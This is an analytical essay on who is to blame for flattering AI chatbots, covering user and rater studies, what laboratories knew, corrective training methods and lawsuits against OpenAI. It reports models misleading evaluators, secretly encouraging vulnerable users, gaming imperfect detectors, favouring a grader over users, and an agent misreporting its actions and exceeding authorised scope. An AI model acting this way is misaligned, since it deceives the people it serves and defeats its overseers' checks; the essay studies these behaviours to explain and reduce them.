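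Nobody has published an experiment in which the same large assistant is trained with and without people's votes and the results are compared. That would settle how much of the flattery comes from human approval. The closest thing is OpenAI's April 2025 update, but the company changed several other things when it added a new signal from users' ratings.

Human approval is therefore only part of the cause. Some raters prefer agreeable answers even when the user is wrong, and a laboratory that trains hard on their votes can turn that preference into a habit in the model. Raters probably contribute most where a company trains directly on users' ratings of their own conversations. They contribute least where other AI models supply the comparisons, because people's votes can then matter only through what those models learned from them earlier. In both cases the laboratory chooses the training text,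 the examples to imitate, the source of the comparisons and how hard to train on them. Most of the differences that researchers have measured between models come from those choices.

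## What raters, users and laboratories could have known

Ignorance usually excuses people, but some ignorance is itself a fault. Philosophers call this culpable ignorance. In an example from the philosopher Holly Smith, a doctor gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes. He doesn't know about the danger only because he hasn't read the journal that described it. Philosophers disagree about whether he is to blame for the injury or only for not reading. Most would agree that a parent who made the same mistake is in a different position, because nobody expects parents to keep up with medical journals.

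Whether someone is to blame for not knowing about flattery depends on what they could have found out, how hard it would have been, and whether they had a reason to look.

### What users notice

The most detailed evidence about users comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). They first measured how often 11 models affirmed something a user had done or was planning to do. The models responded to 3,027 requests for personal advice, 2,000 Reddit posts whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about harmful acts such as forging a signature. On average, they sided with the poster in 51% of the Reddit posts and endorsed 47% of the harmful acts.

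The paper's best-known figure, which The Decoder reported in the same words, is that models affirmed users "49% more often" than people did, but the difference is in percentage points. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) released a preprint under the same title, with a table showing that people affirmed the user in 39.1% of the requests for advice and the models in 77.2% to 94.3%. The models averaged about 87%, which is 48 points higher and more than twice as often. The 49 is probably the average of this 48 and the other two datasets' 51 and 47, although the paper gives no human rate for the harmful acts.

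These rates leave out answers that took no clear position, which were most of the answers from both people and models. If we count every answer, the models still explicitly affirmed the user about twice as often as people did, at about 25% compared with about 12%.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants. In the first two, people imagined being the person at fault in a dilemma from Reddit and read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table compares people who got approval with those who got disapproval.

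| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, with a warm or machine-like reply | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dilemma, with a reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Repairing the relationship meant apologising, doing something to improve the situation, or changing one's own behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving ones. The tone and supposed author of the replies made no detectable difference to these effects. Yet participants rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the approving model more,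 and said they were more likely to use it again.

Cheng and colleagues' experiments had no neutral chatbot. In the live chat, the researchers told the comparison model to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the difference may therefore come from being scolded, and people may have preferred the flattering model partly because the other one condemned them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral chatbot. In one of its experiments, with 1,099 people, users were no more likely to blame the other person after a single conversation with a flattering chatbot than after one with the neutral chatbot. Cheng and colleagues' figures may therefore overstate the effect of flattery compared with an even-handed answer.

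Participants often didn't recognise the flattery, which is the most important result for the question of blame. In their written impressions, 7% of those who had used the flattering model described it as objective or unbiased, and 8% of those who had used the disapproving model said the same of theirs. A user who mistakes flattery for a fair opinion isn't choosing to be flattered when she rates it highly. In a small study reported in *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 people solved problems with two chatbots, one much more sycophantic than the other, and half of them noticed no difference.

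*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who noticed ChatGPT was flattering them because it opened with phrases like "Absolutely phenomenal question". Others asked again while pretending to be someone else, or compared its answers with books and other models. These checks are easy enough that a person about to put her savings into a business should probably try one. If she doesn't, she is being imprudent, but the risk is mostly hers. She wrongs other people through her ignorance only if she also has reason to think her rating will affect what the model tells them.

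Users may also make some allowance for flattery without spotting it in a particular answer. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, asked 1,500 people to make decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a participant's view than against it. Even so, participants who had leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together if they had used the chatbot than if they hadn't. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect the chatbot to take their side and adjust for it. If so, many users know that chatbots flatter, but they can't tell from this alone which answers to mark down.

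### What raters can check

Paid annotators have more reason to check answers than ordinary users, since checking is their job. But training can make the errors harder to find. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained a small model to answer questions about long passages, using a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes. They hired 35 people experienced in this kind of reading to judge the answers. Each had three minutes per answer, and earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one.

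After the training, these evaluators approved the model's answers 9.4 percentage points more often, although the answers were hardly more accurate. They accepted 70.2% of its wrong answers, up from 46.7%. The model had learned to pick out convenient evidence or make some up. False approvals rose by a similar amount when the researchers used a reward model built from the verdicts of people who had worked without a time limit.

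The experiment studied persuasive errors rather than flattery, and it gave raters only three minutes for a passage of several thousand words. It still shows that a conscientious rater with money at stake can reward a falsehood without being at fault for missing it.

Ordinary users who click thumbs up or down may have even less chance of seeing what their ratings do. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other AI models. In one setting, the users described an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and some of them rewarded encouragement. When only 2% did so, the model learned to recognise them from what they revealed about themselves, and it encouraged them while giving everyone else sensible advice. If a model in public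 use did this, nearly all its users would have good reason to think well of it.

Later work suggests that real people are less eager for flattery than those simulated users. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested a chatbot told to be more sycophantic, and people found it less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had about 400 people discuss policies or revise emails with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The two sycophantic versions got no better ratings than the default, but people found the version that put accuracy first less respectful and less satisfying.

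In a separate test, Naveed and Fain pressed each version to abandon its answers to factual questions. The accurate version then got 81.9% right, the default 59.6% and the most sycophantic one 8.7%. Participants never saw these scores, and neither of their tasks depended much on facts, so they had little chance to notice the difference. They gave lower ratings to an assistant that was more willing to disagree with them, but the ratings don't suggest that they wanted to be deceived. Many raters may similarly reward flattery by marking down frankness, without thinking that they like flattery.

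### What the laboratories knew by April 2025

Laboratories are more like the doctor, because they train models for a living, employ people to read the research, and can run their own experiments. A good deal of relevant research was already available when OpenAI released its flattering update to GPT-4o.

| Date | What happened | What a laboratory could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | OpenAI's staff debated whether to let Replika build AI companions with the company's technology | Vulnerable people can come to depend on a chatbot |
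| 2021 | A researcher warned of "sycophant models" | Training on approval may produce models that pursue approval above all else |
| 2022 | Anthropic developed a test for sycophancy | Laboratories can measure the tendency |
| 2023 | Sharma and colleagues examined preference data and tested five assistants, including two of OpenAI's | Human preferences can reward agreement with the user |
| September 2024 | Wen and colleagues trained a model on votes from Chatbot Arena | Approval can rise without accuracy |
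| November 2024 | Williams and colleagues trained models on simulated thumbs-up ratings | This signal in particular can teach a model to please people at their own expense |
| By April 2025 | OpenAI had a written rule against sycophancy in its Model Spec | The company itself regarded the behaviour as a fault |
| 25 April 2025 | OpenAI finished releasing the update | None of its release tests measured sycophancy |

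The early entries are less specific than they look. The 2021 warning appears to be an essay by Ajeya Cotra about future systems much more capable than their overseers. An engineer could accept her argument without expecting ChatGPT to praise the idea of a cereal café. She compared humanity to a child who has inherited a huge company and must hire an adult to run it, when some applicants will do whatever keeps the child happy for now.

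OpenAI's own experience was closer to what later happened. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there, tested the company's technology during the Replika debate and found that it sometimes answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts with disturbing, detailed guidance. Krueger told them that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She said this after the lawsuits began, but the memos and Slack messages from the debate were written in 2020.

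The 2024 papers are the closest match. Williams and colleagues warned about thumbs-up data five months before OpenAI released a model trained with an extra reward signal based on it. They listed people's liking for validation among the reasons such ratings go wrong. Their simulated model hid its bad behaviour from most users. GPT-4o flattered so openly that the public noticed within days, and a laboratory that had prepared for the subtler problem should have been able to catch it.

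OpenAI's written rule on flattery makes it hard to claim that the problem took the company by surprise. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, that the Model Spec had "an entire section" on the subject. A company that writes down a rule for its product has a reason to check whether the product follows it. Georgetown Law points out that OpenAI had also promised the public "rigorous measurement" and "proactive risk mitigation". Some of its staff had raised concerns about this update, so at least part of the company was aware of a possible problem.

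### Knowing of a risk without knowing its size

OpenAI could accept all this and reply that it knew flattery was possible, but not that this update would produce so much of it. Earlier research gives that reply some support. The 2022 study found that RLHF made little difference to how often models echoed users' opinions, and the 2023 study found only a modest preference for agreement. Specialists are also poor at predicting the effects of flattery. Before publishing their results, Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers whether the chatbot would push people with opposite leanings further apart. Of those researchers, 82.3% expected that it would, but it drew people closer together.

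That survey is weaker support than it seems. The researchers were predicting how flattery affects people's decisions, whereas OpenAI had to predict whether its own model would flatter. They also overestimated the harm, so their mistake doesn't justify less care. It gives laboratories more reason to measure instead of relying on predictions, since even specialists can be wrong.

Not knowing the size of a risk is a poor excuse when the size is easy to find out. An engineer who suspects that a bridge is weak, but doesn't know how weak, should inspect it before letting lorries across. If someone at OpenAI had thought there was only a 1% chance that the update would flatter people badly, the expected number of people affected would still have been 5 million, because there were 500 million weekly users. That easily justifies a few days of testing. Suitable tests were already public, and Naveed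 and Fain, a team of two, later ran several of those from the 2022 and 2023 studies on their four versions of GPT-5.4-mini.

It is less certain that such a test would have stopped the release. The 2022 tests measure whether a model echoes a user's opinions, but people complained mostly about the April update's praise and validation, which can increase without more echoing of opinions. The 2023 test of feedback on users' own work is closer to what they complained about. Williams and colleagues also found that their manipulative models often did no worse than before on standard sycophancy tests. OpenAI was still at fault for not testing, but we can't assume that a test would have detected the problem.

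Adler also told Goldman, in the company's favour, that nobody can yet fully solve the problem, because a laboratory that trains a model not to flatter may only teach it not to flatter when people would notice. That does not do much to excuse OpenAI for releasing a model that was noticeably more sycophantic than the one before, though it would be a good defence if critics were blaming the company for not eliminating sycophancy.

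Some of the harms that followed were harder for OpenAI to foresee than the flattery. Cheng and colleagues found that flattery makes people less willing to apologise, but they released their first results in October 2025, so OpenAI could not have known of them in April 2025. OpenAI also said that people had begun using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it hadn't seen as much a year earlier. It did have some evidence from a month-long study of 981 people that it ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. That doesn't show that heavy use caused the problems, since lonely people may talk to chatbots more. OpenAI is therefore easier to blame for the flattery than for all of its effects on people.

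This argument from laboratories becomes less convincing as they collect better figures. In May 2026 Willison quoted Anthropic's figures on conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. A company with such figures knows roughly how large the problem is and where to look for it.

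### What leaderboard operators could have known

The operators of Chatbot Arena had less evidence. By 2024 they knew that laboratories might tailor models to their votes, so they kept most of their data private. The first dated warning about the votes themselves was probably Wen and colleagues' paper that September. Two of its authors worked at the University of California, Berkeley, where Arena began, although this doesn't show that the operators had read it. Still, people who run a voting site have reason to follow research on their votes, much as doctors have reason to follow research on their treatments.

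They could have learned from the paper that a model trained on Arena's votes can become more convincing without becoming more accurate, but not that their voters liked flattery. Their ignorance about flattery in particular therefore seems mostly excusable until the spring of 2025.

Ignorance became much harder to excuse after April 2025, when the Llama 4 Maverick affair and OpenAI's flattering update both became public. Arena could have searched its own records for a preference for flattery, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues later did from outside, so if its operators still didn't know by 2026 whether their voters rewarded flattery, it was because they hadn't checked.

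### Whether a user who knows about the flattery consents to it

If a company tells a user plainly that its model flatters people and she still prefers it, she may have consented to the flattery. In that case, the company does her little or no wrong by providing it.

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 participants discuss a real conflict with a flattering chatbot. Some saw a banner warning that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". They trusted the chatbot slightly less and were slightly less inclined to use it again, by at most about a fifth of a standard deviation. But compared with people who saw no warning, they were about as convinced that they were in the right and no more willing to make amends.

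The warning therefore informed people without protecting them, but their consent could still be valid. A person who knows that wine will cloud her judgment can consent to drinking it. Patients in a drug trial can agree that they may get a placebo without being told, as long as they understand the risks and can leave. A user could also agree to a chatbot that sometimes says nice things it has no grounds for. But she would need a fair idea of the consequences, and it is harder for a flattered user to tell when her judgment is off than for a drinker to tell when she is drunk.

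Most people who choose a flattering model have much less information than this. In the earlier study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried three unlabeled chatbots, one flattering, one neutral and one that challenged them, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those are good reasons to like a conversation, but a few minutes of talk could not tell them about longer-term effects, and people cannot consent to effects they have never heard of. When the researchers followed other participants for three weeks, those with the flattering chatbot became slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than those with the neutral one, scoring 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale.

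Even fully informed consent covers only the person who gives it. A user who asks for reassurance after a quarrel can accept the risk to her own judgment, but her partner, who may wait longer for an apology, hasn't agreed to this, and neither have the strangers who will use the next model if her thumbs up helps to train it. A laboratory could respect her choice by giving her the flattering assistant while keeping her ratings of it out of the data used to train models for other people.

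## Which corrections work, and who can make them

A person can't have a duty to correct flattery unless she can do something about it. Laboratories have the most remedies because they can change the training itself, though the evidence for some of these remedies is still mostly theoretical. Leaderboard operators, outside assessors and users can do less, and some of their remedies depend on information that only a laboratory has.

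### Taking away the reward for agreement

Training can increase flattery when agreeing answers earn slightly more reward than corrections, so an obvious remedy is to subtract the difference. Shapira and colleagues work out how much to subtract. When a user's claim is false, the laboratory takes a fixed penalty, λ, off the reward of every answer that agrees with it. The smallest penalty that stops training from raising the rate of agreement is

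λ = (1/β) × ln(M_agree / M_correct)

where M_agree is the average of e^(β × reward) over the base model's agreeing answers, and M_correct is the same average over its corrections. If the formula gives a negative number, the laboratory needs no penalty.

In the invented example, the agreeing answer's reward is about 0.20 higher, so the penalty is 0.20. With this penalty, a model that agreed half the time before training still agrees half the time after training at a pressure of 10, instead of 88% of the time. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the ways to prevent the increase, this one keeps the model closest to what ordinary training would have produced. Every agreeing answer loses the same amount, so the model keeps the other preferences it learned from raters, such as favoring clear corrections over muddled ones.

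The penalty only stops training from making the model agree with users' mistakes more often. If the base model agreed with half of them, the finished model will too. To bring the rate down to 10%, the laboratory would have to subtract about 0.42. A larger penalty also does more damage when the laboratory has misjudged a claim, because penalising agreement with a true claim teaches the model to contradict people who are right.

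The right penalty can also depend on the pressure. In the earlier case, the model had one correction and ten ways of agreeing, one of them unusually charming. There, the laboratory needs no penalty at very low pressure, a penalty of 0.92 at a pressure of 1, and 2.71 at a pressure of 10. Even with the right penalty, half the model's answers at a pressure of 10 agree with the user, and almost all of those are the charming one.

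The main difficulty is detecting agreement during training. Users often only hint at what they believe, and a model can endorse a belief by choosing which facts to mention. Shapira and colleagues suggest using an AI judge, a small model trained for the purpose, or a probe that detects agreement from the model's internal activity. But they warn that a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit its errors.

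The invented example shows how badly this could go. Suppose the detector misses some agreeing answers, raters like these as much as the agreeing answers it catches, and the laboratory subtracts 0.20 only from those it catches. The model actually agrees 50% of the time before training, and the pressure is 10.

| Agreeing answers the detector misses | Agreement it reports before training | Agreement it reports after training | Real agreement after training |
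|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5% | 48% | 41% | 57% |
| 20% | 40% | 24% | 70% |
| 50% | 25% | 10% | 81% |

When the detector misses more flattery, the correction achieves less but looks more successful. A laboratory that used the same detector for training and testing would conclude that it had reduced flattery when flattery had increased. It should therefore test the finished model with a different detector and have people check some of the answers.

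Correcting the reward has some experimental support. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted a signal of agreement from the reward and got less sycophantic answers when they picked the best of several. Shapira and colleagues' own correction is still theoretical, and they leave open how much of the usefulness of preference training it would preserve. It also applies only to agreement with false claims. Praise and false agreement are largely separate inside a model, so a laboratory would need another remedy for praise.

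### Changing who rates, and when

A laboratory could instead try to collect ratings that favour agreement less. If Shapira and colleagues are right that people reward sycophancy more when they rate answers to their own prompts, the laboratory could have one group write the prompts and another rate the answers.

Suppose that people who hold a false belief choose the agreeing answer 70% of the time, and everyone else chooses it 45% of the time. If the people who wrote the mistaken prompts also rate the answers, a model that starts out agreeing 50% of the time will agree almost always after training at a pressure of 10. If strangers rate the answers instead, and 30% of them share the belief, they choose the agreeing answer in only 52.5% of comparisons, and the model ends up agreeing 73% of the time. On these numbers, using strangers as raters helps a good deal but leaves a serious problem, because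 many mistakes are common. A stranger may also prefer an answer because it sounds kind, even if she knows it is wrong.

The separation also has drawbacks. A stranger doesn't know what the writer needed, so they may be worse at judging whether an answer helped. Thumbs ratings come from the person who asked the question, so the laboratory would have to give them less weight or pay other people to rate the same answers. The second option would let strangers read users' conversations.

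Even a rater with no stake in a prompt may judge differently from one week to the next. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that stressful working conditions can change what annotators reward. An annotator who has spent weeks labelling disturbing material might come to prefer answers that offer comfort quickly and strongly. These effects would mostly cancel out in a large dataset if they were independent across annotators and had no consistent direction, but not if the strain lasts and pushes annotators' choices the same way.

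Suppose rested annotators choose the agreeing response over the correcting one half the time, and strained annotators choose it 60% of the time. If half the ratings come from strained annotators, the agreeing response wins 55% of comparisons, as in the invented example. The usual quality check is whether annotators agree with one another, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that this doesn't remove a shared bias, since people worn out in the same way may agree very well.

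They propose auditing models' answers for signs of such shifts, including how early and how strongly an answer validates the user. They also make five falsifiable predictions and outline a pilot study on publicly available models. So far this is a hypothesis and a method. Most public evidence of psychological strain concerns people who label harmful content rather than people who compare ordinary answers, though the same workers may do both jobs. The bias they describe is broader than sycophancy, because strain could change what an annotator rewards whether or not an answer agrees with the user.

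Outsiders can audit a model's answers, but public datasets seldom record how long annotators had been working, when they took breaks or what they had read before. A laboratory or its contractor could keep those records and ask rested annotators to judge a sample of the same pairs again. This would be a cheap test of the hypothesis, and it might also reveal working conditions that the employer should improve anyway.

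Laboratories could also ask for ratings later. A user who hears that her business plan is brilliant may give a thumbs up that evening and a much lower rating after three banks have turned her down. Later feedback would take longer to collect, be scarcer and partly reflect luck, since good plans fail too. It would probably work worst for personal advice. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people who received approval became more convinced that they were in the right. Someone who never apologises after a quarrel may still think a month later that the chatbot advised her well.

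### Tests that can stop a release

A laboratory can test a new model for flattery before release without knowing what causes it. It gives the old and new models the same mistaken claims and mediocre work, compares their answers, and holds the new model back if it is clearly worse. If each model is given 1,000 mistaken claims, a rise in agreement from 10% to 15% would be more than three standard errors, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. Running the test costs very little, but acting on the result costs much more.

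Before April 2025, OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track overall progress than to block a launch. After rolling back the April update, it promised to block launches over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, including on the basis of "proxy measurements or qualitative signals". Under that rule, OpenAI could have stopped the April update because its testers were uneasy about it.

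OpenAI also planned to let some users try certain models early and comment on them directly. Users can explain in a comment that a model is pleasant but too quick to agree, which they can't do with a thumbs up. But people who volunteer to try a new model probably like chatbots more than most people do, so their approval would be weak evidence of how the model affects everyone else.

In September 2026 OpenAI showed that it could withhold a model over its behaviour. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* in The Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and that it continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes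 using outside tools when this might be unsafe. She said it was worse than its predecessor in both respects. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, also describes poor results in two evaluations, one on authorised scope and one on reporting actions.

Although none of these faults is flattery, the decision weakens the excuse that competition leaves a laboratory no choice. OpenAI gave up a model that Zeff describes as better than its earlier ones at writing and at completing difficult tasks unaided. But it gave up less than it might have, because it had other new products to sell. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before.

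OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker evidence about what it would do with a flattering model. Customers dislike an agent that misreports its work or uses their accounts without asking, so the company's commercial interest and its duty both favoured holding the model back. A flattering model may do well in user trials, and then commercial interest would conflict with duty. OpenAI's promise covers that case, but this decision didn't test whether the company would keep it.

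### Correcting a leaderboard's scores

Leaderboard operators can't retrain a model, but they can stop rewarding some of the tricks that win votes. The usual method adds the style of the answers to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B + w × (x_A − x_B))))

Here s is a model's score and x is a feature of its answer, such as its length. The operator estimates w and the scores together from the votes. If longer answers win more often than the models' scores can explain, w is positive, and a model no longer gains rank just by writing longer answers.

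This adjustment doesn't correct for anything the operator hasn't measured. "Yes, you're right, it was 1912" and "No, I'm afraid it was 1913" are almost the same in length and layout, so adjusting for length and layout doesn't correct a preference for the first. Meta's experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, for instance, stayed near the top of the leaderboard after such an adjustment.

Arena could add agreement to the formula. In the votes that Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined, when one answer was more agreeable than the other, it won 59% of the time. If agreement alone were responsible, the advantage would amount to about 63 points on Arena's scale, enough to move a model past many competitors. Some of that advantage is deserved, because a good answer agrees with the user when the user is right. Arena would therefore need to judge whether each user's claim was sound, probably with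 an AI grader, whose mistakes would affect the rankings.

Adjusting the scores also leaves the votes unchanged. Laboratories that want a high adjusted rank have less reason to make their models flatter users, but a model trained on Arena's raw votes still learns the same preference for flattery.

A separate score for flattery would be simpler, and the Alignment Index that Arena introduced in October 2026 would be a natural place for it. Alignment covers many kinds of behaviour, so the index's name doesn't show whether it includes flattery. The alignment tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, for example, concerned deception and unauthorised actions. An index that combined these behaviours into one number could rank a flattering model highly if it behaved well otherwise. Arena would have to publish separate results for false agreement and excessive praise to give laboratories a reason to reduce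 flattery.

### What outside assessors can measure

*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) illustrates the problem with broad tests. It evaluates 24 leading models in 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, using AI scoring that the researchers checked against human judges. Its public leaderboard, *Behavioural AI Safety Evaluations*, lists avoiding sycophancy under honesty, along with admitting uncertainty and not making things up.

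The 904 scenarios cover 37 behaviours, an average of about 24 per behaviour. If a model passed 80% of 24 sycophancy scenarios, the standard error would be about 8 percentage points, so the test could hardly distinguish it from a model that passed 90%. The researchers also found that a general factor explains much of the variation between models, so a model that does well on some behaviours tends to do well on others. A good overall result is therefore some evidence that a model doesn't flatter much, but a model could still do well overall and flatter users.

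The more specific measurements of 2026 models given earlier produce very different figures because they measure different things: excessive praise, sycophancy in personal guidance, and answers abandoned under pressure. They can't be averaged into a single rate of flattery or used to rank GPT-5.4-mini against Claude. Finding out whether models are improving requires repeating the same test on successive models.

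AI labs may have made progress since some of these tests. TWiT.tv's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) describes research from the University of Cincinnati and Texas A&M in which repeated objections could get a chatbot to repeat an obvious falsehood, such as the Earth being flat. The University of Cincinnati says that AI companies have since made substantial changes to address sycophancy, but it does not give a rate for any particular model.

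Tests from outside also show only what a model does. They can't show how much weight a laboratory gave to users' ratings, or whether it saw a warning and launched anyway. Assessors who work inside the company might be able to find out. OpenAI announced such arrangements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* had announced in October that six people from METR would have access much like employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

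Assessors with this kind of access could compare versions of a model from before and after a new reward signal was added, or check whether the company ran its sycophancy tests and what it did about the results. What they examine depends on their agreement with the company, so an assessor who has agreed to look for dangerous capabilities may never look at the thumbs-up data. An assessor who finds a problem can only report it, and the company decides whether to fix it.

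### What users and raters can change

Users can't alter a model's training by themselves, but they can change some of the information it has about them. Calacci (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used two weeks of conversations from 38 people to test how context affects models. Memory profiles, which summarise information about a user, were associated with the largest increases in overly affirmative answers, including 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models also reflected a user's viewpoint more, but only when they could accurately infer it from the context.

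So a user who wants an honest opinion could turn memory off or open a temporary chat. She would lose the convenience of an assistant that knows her circumstances, which may matter if she is asking about her health. These steps also won't always work. Some models became more sycophantic even when the added context didn't come from a user, and Llama 4 Scout's overly affirmative answers rose by 15%. A new chat is still a better precaution than a warning label. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warning labels hardly changed the effect of flattery on people's judgments.

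Users can also test an assistant themselves. On a programme described by TWiT.tv, Mikah Sargent asked GPT-6 for the capital of Australia, then insisted more and more firmly that it was Sydney. He also described a made-up argument to ChatGPT from each side, to see whether it would support whoever was asking. The second test is more useful for personal advice because it needs no correct answer. If the chatbot supports both parties in incompatible claims, its support is weak evidence that either is right. Sargent turned personalisation off, which made the tests fairer, but people who normally use memory should also try them with it on.

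These precautions do little for anyone except the person who takes them. Improving the training data requires better questions for raters, which have to come from a laboratory or a leaderboard operator. A form could include "Was this correct?" and "Did you enjoy reading it?" as separate questions, with an option for "I can't tell". A laboratory could then stop treating a pleasant tone as evidence of accuracy. It could also show annotators a reliable source before they choose, which would make them less likely to reward a persuasive falsehood.

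Both changes would make rating slower, and ordinary users would probably skip a longer form. A laboratory could give the longer form to only a small random sample of users and use their answers to check what the ordinary thumbs ratings reward. Knowing more wouldn't remove every bias. A well-informed rater may still mark down a correction that sounds cold, though she would at least be judging its tone deliberately.

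### Whether other graders could replace the crowd

If people reward flattery, a laboratory might prefer to train models on something other than their approval. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for feedback based on explicit rules or supervision by other models, which could avoid inheriting annotators' biases. Software can check a sum or a computer program directly, but somebody still has to write the rules or choose the AI judge for a cover letter or advice about a quarrel. Those rules and judges can favour flattery too, as the criteria for social harmony did in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment.

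A better grader doesn't automatically solve another problem, which is that reinforcement learning may teach a model to please whoever grades it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied this using versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then checked whose wishes it followed. Later versions followed the grader's wishes more.

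Just as a model trained on users' approval may learn to tell a user that her poem is brilliant, a model trained on a strict judge's approval may learn to say what the judge likes. The second model will look honest while the judge rewards honest corrections, but it might stop correcting people when it has reason to think that no such judge will see the answer.

The experiment doesn't show that released models do this. It used one model's training run, without the safety training laboratories normally add, and the researchers had to create the conflict between the grader and everybody else. But it does give laboratories a reason not to rely on the same grader for both training and testing a model. Somebody else has to check how the model treats people in ordinary use, including people whose ratings are never used in its training.

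## How courts and regulators are assigning responsibility

Most legal action over flattering chatbots so far is against OpenAI. Users, their families and several state governments have sued the company. No court appears to have decided yet whether flattery makes a chatbot defective, so the plaintiffs' accounts of what ChatGPT did, and why, are still allegations.

### The private suits over GPT-4o

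Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued that August, in what Courthouse News called the first known wrongful death suit against OpenAI. In their amended complaint, *Matthew Raine and Maria Raine v. OpenAI, Inc*, they allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to make people depend on it. The features they blame include "heightened sycophancy", a memory for personal details and human-like displays of empathy.

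Besides flattery, they allege that OpenAI dropped a rule that ChatGPT should refuse to discuss self-harm and instructed it to stay in the conversation instead. If that instruction caused most of the harm, users' ratings contributed little. The thumbs-up signal that OpenAI added in its late April 2025 update can't explain Adam's death, because he died about two weeks earlier. But OpenAI had reportedly trained earlier updates on users' preferences, so they may still have shaped the model he used.

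Seven more private suits followed in California in November 2025. In one of them, *Allan Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc.* (2025), a Canadian businessman alleges that ChatGPT persuaded him over three weeks in May 2025 that he had made a revolutionary mathematical discovery. Brooks says he asked it for a reality check more than 50 times and that it reassured him every time. He then described the discovery to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was real at close to zero. His lawyers cite an analysis of one long conversation in which OpenAI's safety tools flagged 83% of ChatGPT's messages for excessive validation.

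Brooks's lawyers also directly blame the training, arguing that teaching a model to maximise human feedback gives it "a perverse incentive structure", a phrase that appears to come from Williams and colleagues' study of simulated users. They add that OpenAI deliberately adjusted its reward model to favour user satisfaction, and they quote its admission that the April changes weakened the signal holding sycophancy in check.

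The lawyers may have trouble connecting that signal to Brooks. OpenAI began withdrawing the April update on the 28th, and the conversations he complains about took place in May. He was presumably using the restored March version or a successor. The March version was reportedly one of the updates Altman had called too sycophantic, so the decision to restore it may matter more to this case than the decision to launch the April update. The lawyers also credit "OpenAI's own research" with findings that closely match those of Cheng and colleagues, who did not work for OpenAI.

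### What the plaintiffs have to prove

Both the Raines and Brooks rely on the law of defective products. Under strict product liability, a company can be liable for a defective design even if it took reasonable care. California courts ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or whether the risks of the design outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, they also consider safer designs that were feasible at the time. In August 2025 OpenAI said that GPT-5 had made significant progress in reducing sycophancy compared with GPT-4o, according to Fortune. That is some evidence that a less flattering design was possible, but it doesn't show that OpenAI could have built one when it launched GPT-4o in May 2024.

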